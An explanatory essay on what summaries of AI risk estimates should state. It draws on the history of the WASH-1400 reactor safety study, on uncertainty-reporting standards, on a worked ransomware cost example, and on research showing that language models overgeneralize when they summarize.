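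Part of the disagreement is about dates. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years and another helps only if it arrives later. Ord gives early arrival a 20% chance, so the first project has to do more than four times as much good as the second to be the better choice. The reader gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. At 50%, the first project has to do only slightly more good than the second. The two estimates are for different milestones, but the gap between them is large enough to explain much of the dispute. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026 support the reader's side.

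The best response to an uncertain date also depends on who is deciding. One researcher can reasonably specialize in preparing for dangerous AI to arrive early if enough others are preparing for later dates. A government is responsible for the whole range of dates. It also has to justify any restrictions to the people they affect, as Narayanan and Kapoor insist. This is easier for measures that would be worth having at any credible date, such as training more people to test AI systems. A ban on large training runs is harder to justify because its value depends much more on how soon dangerous AI would otherwise arrive.

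## What a summary of a risk model should state

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first detailed attempt to calculate the probability of a major reactor accident. Engineers still use its method. But within four years the commission withdrew its support for the executive summary, partly because the summary gave readers too little idea of how uncertain the results were.

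### The executive summary of WASH-1400

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. They traced chains of failures that could lead to an accident, estimated the probability of each link and combined them, much as SaferAI later did for cyberattacks. The 12-page executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), as WASH-1400 is also called, included these results:

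| Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| The core of a particular reactor melts | 1 in 20,000 |
| A core melts at one of 100 reactors | 1 in 200 |
| An accident at one of 100 reactors kills 1,000 people or more | 1 in 1 million |
| A meteor kills 1,000 people or more | 1 in 1 million |
| A reactor accident kills a particular person who lives near a reactor | 1 in 5 billion |

The text gave no range for any of these figures. Rasmussen's team put the uncertainty in notes under three charts. The notes gave a factor of 5 either way for the probabilities of nuclear accidents and a factor of 4 for the number of deaths, but did not give how likely the true figures were to lie within those limits.

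For an estimated core melt frequency of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, an uncertainty factor of 5 in either direction gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. For 100 reactors, the upper end is 1 in 40 a year, or about a 40% chance of at least one core melt in 20 years, which few readers would infer from "1 in 20,000" alone.

The charts of "fatalities" also counted only people who would die soon after an accident, as a footnote explained. They left out the extra cancers, which a table elsewhere in the summary put at 170 a year, mostly spread over a few decades, for an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance at each reactor.

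### What the Lewis review found

After a congressman complained about the executive summary, the commission asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated range was too narrow (*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right even though there was no way to check them.

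The reviewers had found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team gave reactor operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, which made the risk look higher. It probably also made the risk look too low by underestimating the chance that one event, such as a fire, would disable several safety systems at once. The reviewers thought a factor of 5 was too small to cover these errors, but did not have time to work out a better one.

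Their clearest example concerns the control rods that shut a reactor down. Each rod had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. If the rods fail independently, that chance is one in a trillion. If 1% of the failures that stop one rod also stop the other two, it is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in 2 million, 500 times as high.

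Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". Nobody had reason to think the truth lay midway between the two answers on a logarithmic scale, and the reviewers considered the lower answer absurd. The final range did not include the uncertainty from this step, because the calculation had replaced two very different answers with one number. For data this scarce, the reviewers preferred to give an upper and a lower bound and carry both through the rest of the calculation.

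The study also examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the range. One of the two had an automatic pump switch that cut its calculated probability of one type of core melt by a factor of ten, and many of the other 98 lacked that switch.

Too narrow a range also makes the mean too low, as in the three-factor example. Suppose the risk has a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 in 20,000, and the factor of 5 described a 90% interval around it. The mean would then be about 1 in 12,400. If the interval should have been a factor of 20 either way (an invented figure), the mean would be about 1 in 3,800, with the same median.

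The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US electricity industry, was less worried. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the results were too optimistic by less than a factor of four, if at all, and were most likely too pessimistic. But Frank von Hippel, one of Lewis's own reviewers, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than a few hundred reactor-years of experience had already established.

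Other criticisms concerned labels. Some readers mistook the study's medians for means and concluded that it predicted a lower failure rate than it did. Readers often could not tell whether a probability came from tests, a model or somebody's judgement. Several critics had asked the team to change "fatalities" to "early fatalities" on the summary's charts, but the team had not.

Lewis and colleagues thought the executive summary had the wrong purpose. Such summaries are normally for busy decision-makers, but this one addressed the public in a "generally soothing tone" and compared the risks of reactors with those of cars and hurricanes. Both the public and policymakers read it far more widely than any other part of the study. The reviewers would have preferred a separate document for the comparisons.

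### What the commission withdrew and what it kept

In January 1979 the commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress its response (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. Staff could hand out the summary only with the Lewis review, and had to mention the wide uncertainty whenever they used the overall results to compare nuclear power with other risks.

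The same statement supported wider use of the method, which Lewis's group had found sound. The method is useful for ranking dangers even when the total risk estimate is doubtful, because an error that affects every chain of failures equally does not change their order. For example, the study had traced much of the core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a valve problem, which engineers had since fixed. It had also found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk, though the reviewers complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this.

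Ten weeks after Hendrie's letter, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Wellock (2021) writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that WASH-1400 had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident, and that the study's credibility was restored. Bartel (2016) writes in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that the commission formally endorsed the method in a 1995 policy statement.

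With a better summary, readers of WASH-1400 would have known which of its numbers to doubt, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have had less to retract, even though the numbers themselves would have been just as doubtful.

### What existing standards require

Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and health statisticians all have rules for reporting uncertain findings. The IPCC's 2010 guidance to authors separates likelihood, the probability that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Unlike the likelihood terms, the five confidence levels, from very low to very high, do not stand for probabilities.

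Under ICD 203, a directive for US intelligence agencies, analysts must explain the basis of their uncertainty and separate information from their own assumptions and judgements. Where appropriate, they should also name developments that would change how certain they are.

GATHER, published in 2016, is an 18-item checklist for global health estimates such as the number of deaths from malaria. It requires researchers to define the quantity, the population and the period, and to report the uncertainty numerically. They must also list which sources of uncertainty they accounted for and which they did not, and explain why an estimate has changed since the last edition. Most of this goes into the full report, so GATHER is less useful for deciding what a short summary should state.

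The three standards conflict in places. The IPCC lets authors put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. Its 2021 report, for instance, gives a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C for the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, followed by "high confidence" in brackets. ICD 203 forbids this combination because a hurried reader could misunderstand it, for example by taking "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is unlikely.

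Their scales also differ. A 40% chance is "unlikely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" for the IPCC. If the evidence is too thin for a probability, the IPCC lets authors give only a level of confidence, while GATHER requires a numerical measure of uncertainty for every estimate. For such cases, Lewis's reviewers suggested the compromise of giving bounds without a central figure, provided the bounds are narrow enough to be useful.

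For AI risk, the best way to keep readers from mistaking a confidence rating for a probability is to give the probability as a number and describe the evidence instead of grading it. "One analyst's guess" tells readers more than "low confidence". It also fits into the same sentence as the number, so an editor who shortens the summary is less likely to separate the two.

### Ten things to state

The standards and the mistakes in WASH-1400 suggest ten items for a summary of an AI risk estimate:

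| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The quantity and its unit | "Fatalities" in WASH-1400's charts left out later deaths from cancer. An AI loss could be a total or only the uplift. |
| The period | A chance of 1 in 200 a year is about 1 in 10 over 20 years. |
| The condition | WASH-1400's estimates of early deaths assumed good medical care for everyone exposed. With minimal care there would be about three times as many. |
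| The central estimate, named as a mean, median or mode | Readers who took WASH-1400's medians for means thought the predicted risk was lower than it was. |
| The interval and its level | "A factor of 5 either way" could be a 50% interval or a 99% one. |
| The uncertainties it includes and leaves out | Rasmussen's team did not widen its range to cover the 98 reactors it had not studied in detail. |
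| Whose judgement it is, and how many people gave it | Nine experts and one language model playing five roles could produce equally wide ranges. |
| Whether it is a model's output or an all-things-considered forecast | Lifland's own median for the automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the model's. |
| The date | The AI Futures Project moved its central estimates three times in 2026. |
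| The evidence that would change it | Experts on biological risk gave a median five times as high if AI matched virologists on one test. |

Some conditions are easy to overlook because the analyst thinks of them as part of the method. Rasmussen's team assumed that doctors from all over the country would help after a serious accident, but the executive summary of their report did not mention this. Lewis and colleagues thought the doctors probably would help, but found that nobody had properly planned for it. An AI risk model that keeps companies' defences fixed makes a similar assumption, and readers may not notice it unless the summary states it.

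The hardest item to write is probably the list of what a range leaves out, because it could go on forever. A practical rule is to name an omission if it could move the central estimate outside the interval or if it affects the reader's decision. A link between factors that the model treats as independent often meets one of these tests, but rounding errors in the inputs don't.

### One summary at three lengths

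The three-factor estimate from earlier, with a median loss of $1 million a year, can serve as an example. Suppose it concerns ransomware attacks on one country's hospitals by criminals who use AI, and that one analyst made it on 5 December 2026 for the following year. A bad summary might read:

> AI is making ransomware attacks on hospitals significantly more dangerous by helping criminals launch more attacks, get into more networks and do more damage. The model estimates the cost at $1 million a year, with considerable uncertainty.

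The first sentence isn't even a result of the model. The analyst estimated total losses from these attacks and had no baseline, so the estimate cannot show whether AI made anything worse. The second sentence describes a mechanism without its size. The third gives a median without naming it, and "considerable uncertainty" could mean 20% or a factor of 23. A full version would be:

> AI-assisted ransomware attacks will cost the country's hospitals an expected $6.1 million in 2027. This is a mean, and most of it comes from a small chance of very high losses. The median is $1 million, with a 90% interval from $44,000 to $23 million. These figures cover total losses from such attacks, not the increase that AI causes, and assume that hospitals do not improve their defences. The interval describes one analyst's uncertainty about the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage from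 each success. It applies to the average yearly loss, not the actual loss in 2027, which could easily be zero. The model treats the three inputs as independent. If they are moderately linked, so that high values tend to occur together, the mean could be about $33 million. The figures are the model's output on 5 December 2026, and the analyst has not adjusted them for what it leaves out, such as new kinds of attack. The damage from each success is the largest source of uncertainty. If hospital records showed that it is $5 million instead of $1 million, the median would rise to $5 million and the mean to about $11.5 million.

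The $33 million assumes a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier calculation. The correlation changes the mean but not the median, so an analyst who reports a mean should be especially careful to state any assumption of independence.

The summary should also include the warning about the actual loss. At the median values, 100 attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, produce one success a year on average. But if successes occur at random, there is a 37% chance of having none in a given year.

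If there is space for only three sentences, the summary could be:

> In December 2026, one analyst modelled how much AI-assisted ransomware would cost the country's hospitals in 2027. The mean estimate was $6 million and the median was $1 million, with a 90% interval from $44,000 to $23 million. The model assumes that hospitals do not improve their defences, and that the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they cause are independent. If high values of these three tend to occur together, the mean could be about $33 million. Records of the actual cost of successful attacks would change the estimate most.

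This version keeps the independence assumption because that assumption could multiply the mean by five. It drops the explanation of why the mean is so far above the median, since readers can see the gap from the two figures. Only the word "expected" now distinguishes the average from the actual loss, and some readers will miss it. That is a drawback, but a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on security over several years can manage without the explanation.

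One sentence can still hold six of the ten items:

> One analyst's model puts the expected (mean) cost of AI-assisted ransomware to the country's hospitals in 2027 at $6 million, with a 90% chance that the actual cost is between $44,000 and $23 million.

The choice of the mean over the median is debatable. The mean depends more on shaky assumptions, and the analyst thinks there is an 83% chance that the expected cost is lower than the mean. But a ministry that compared the median with the price of better security would spend far too little, so if it sees only one figure, the mean would do less harm. For an arrival date, the median would usually be better.

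The sentence also leaves out the condition that defences stay unchanged, which is tolerable only because readers would assume roughly that for the next year anyway. A condition has to stay, even in a headline, if the number would be very different without it. For example, the biological risk survey's 1.5% chance of an epidemic is badly misleading without "if AI matches a top team of virologists".

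### What gets lost when others shorten a summary

An analyst controls the first summary but not the ones other people make from it. Van der Bles and colleagues describe the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. The intelligence assessments behind it included warnings that some of the evidence was limited. An official inquiry found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the dossier had left out these warnings or not made them clear enough. The government had wanted a document to support its policy, while the intelligence committee had tried to give a neutral assessment.

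Language models now write many summaries, and they can leave out qualifications. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for broader conclusions in the summaries. A model might turn a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general, or change "was effective" to "is effective".

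Most of the models overgeneralized even when Peters and Chin-Yee asked for accuracy. The three worst, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the language models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization as summaries written by people, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 8. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

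Developers have since replaced the models in that study, so its percentages may not apply to the models of late 2026. Peters and Chin-Yee also studied generalizations, not whether summaries keep intervals. Still, the same kinds of change would clearly damage a risk estimate. For example, "The median of 46 experts in 2025 was 0.3%" could become "experts put the risk at 0.3%", which omits the date, the statistic and the size of the panel.

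The cases in this section suggest that people are more likely to repeat a qualification when it is in the same phrase as the number than when it is in a note or a later sentence, although none of the cases is a controlled test. Anyone who copied a chart labelled "early fatalities" would probably have copied the word "early", while the footnote in WASH-1400 was easy to omit. Similarly, "between $44,000 and $23 million" is harder to cut than "subject to considerable uncertainty", because an editor who cuts the range has to replace it with another number.

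It also helps to make the source the subject of the sentence, as in "one analyst's model puts the cost at", and to put any important condition first. "If AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk is 1.25%" is hard to shorten without noticing the "if". Analysts can easily test their wording by asking a colleague and several language models to cut the summary to one sentence, then rewriting whatever the shortened versions left out.

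### Whether a full statement is too long

The full ten-item summary belongs at the front of a technical report, not in a briefing note. Ministers and executives tend to read a few lines at most, so they are unlikely to read all ten items, and a long list of caveats can hide the one that matters.

But the one-sentence version above is shorter than the bad summary, at 32 words to 43. The bad summary used its space for the phrase "significantly more dangerous", a mechanism that most readers could have guessed, and a general warning about uncertainty. Such warnings give readers less information than a numerical range, and in the experiments on trust they also did more harm.

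The 1975 executive summary of WASH-1400 gave its most important figure without the range, "between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had room for it, since the summary was 12 pages long and included the yearly risk of death from lightning, tornadoes and falling objects.
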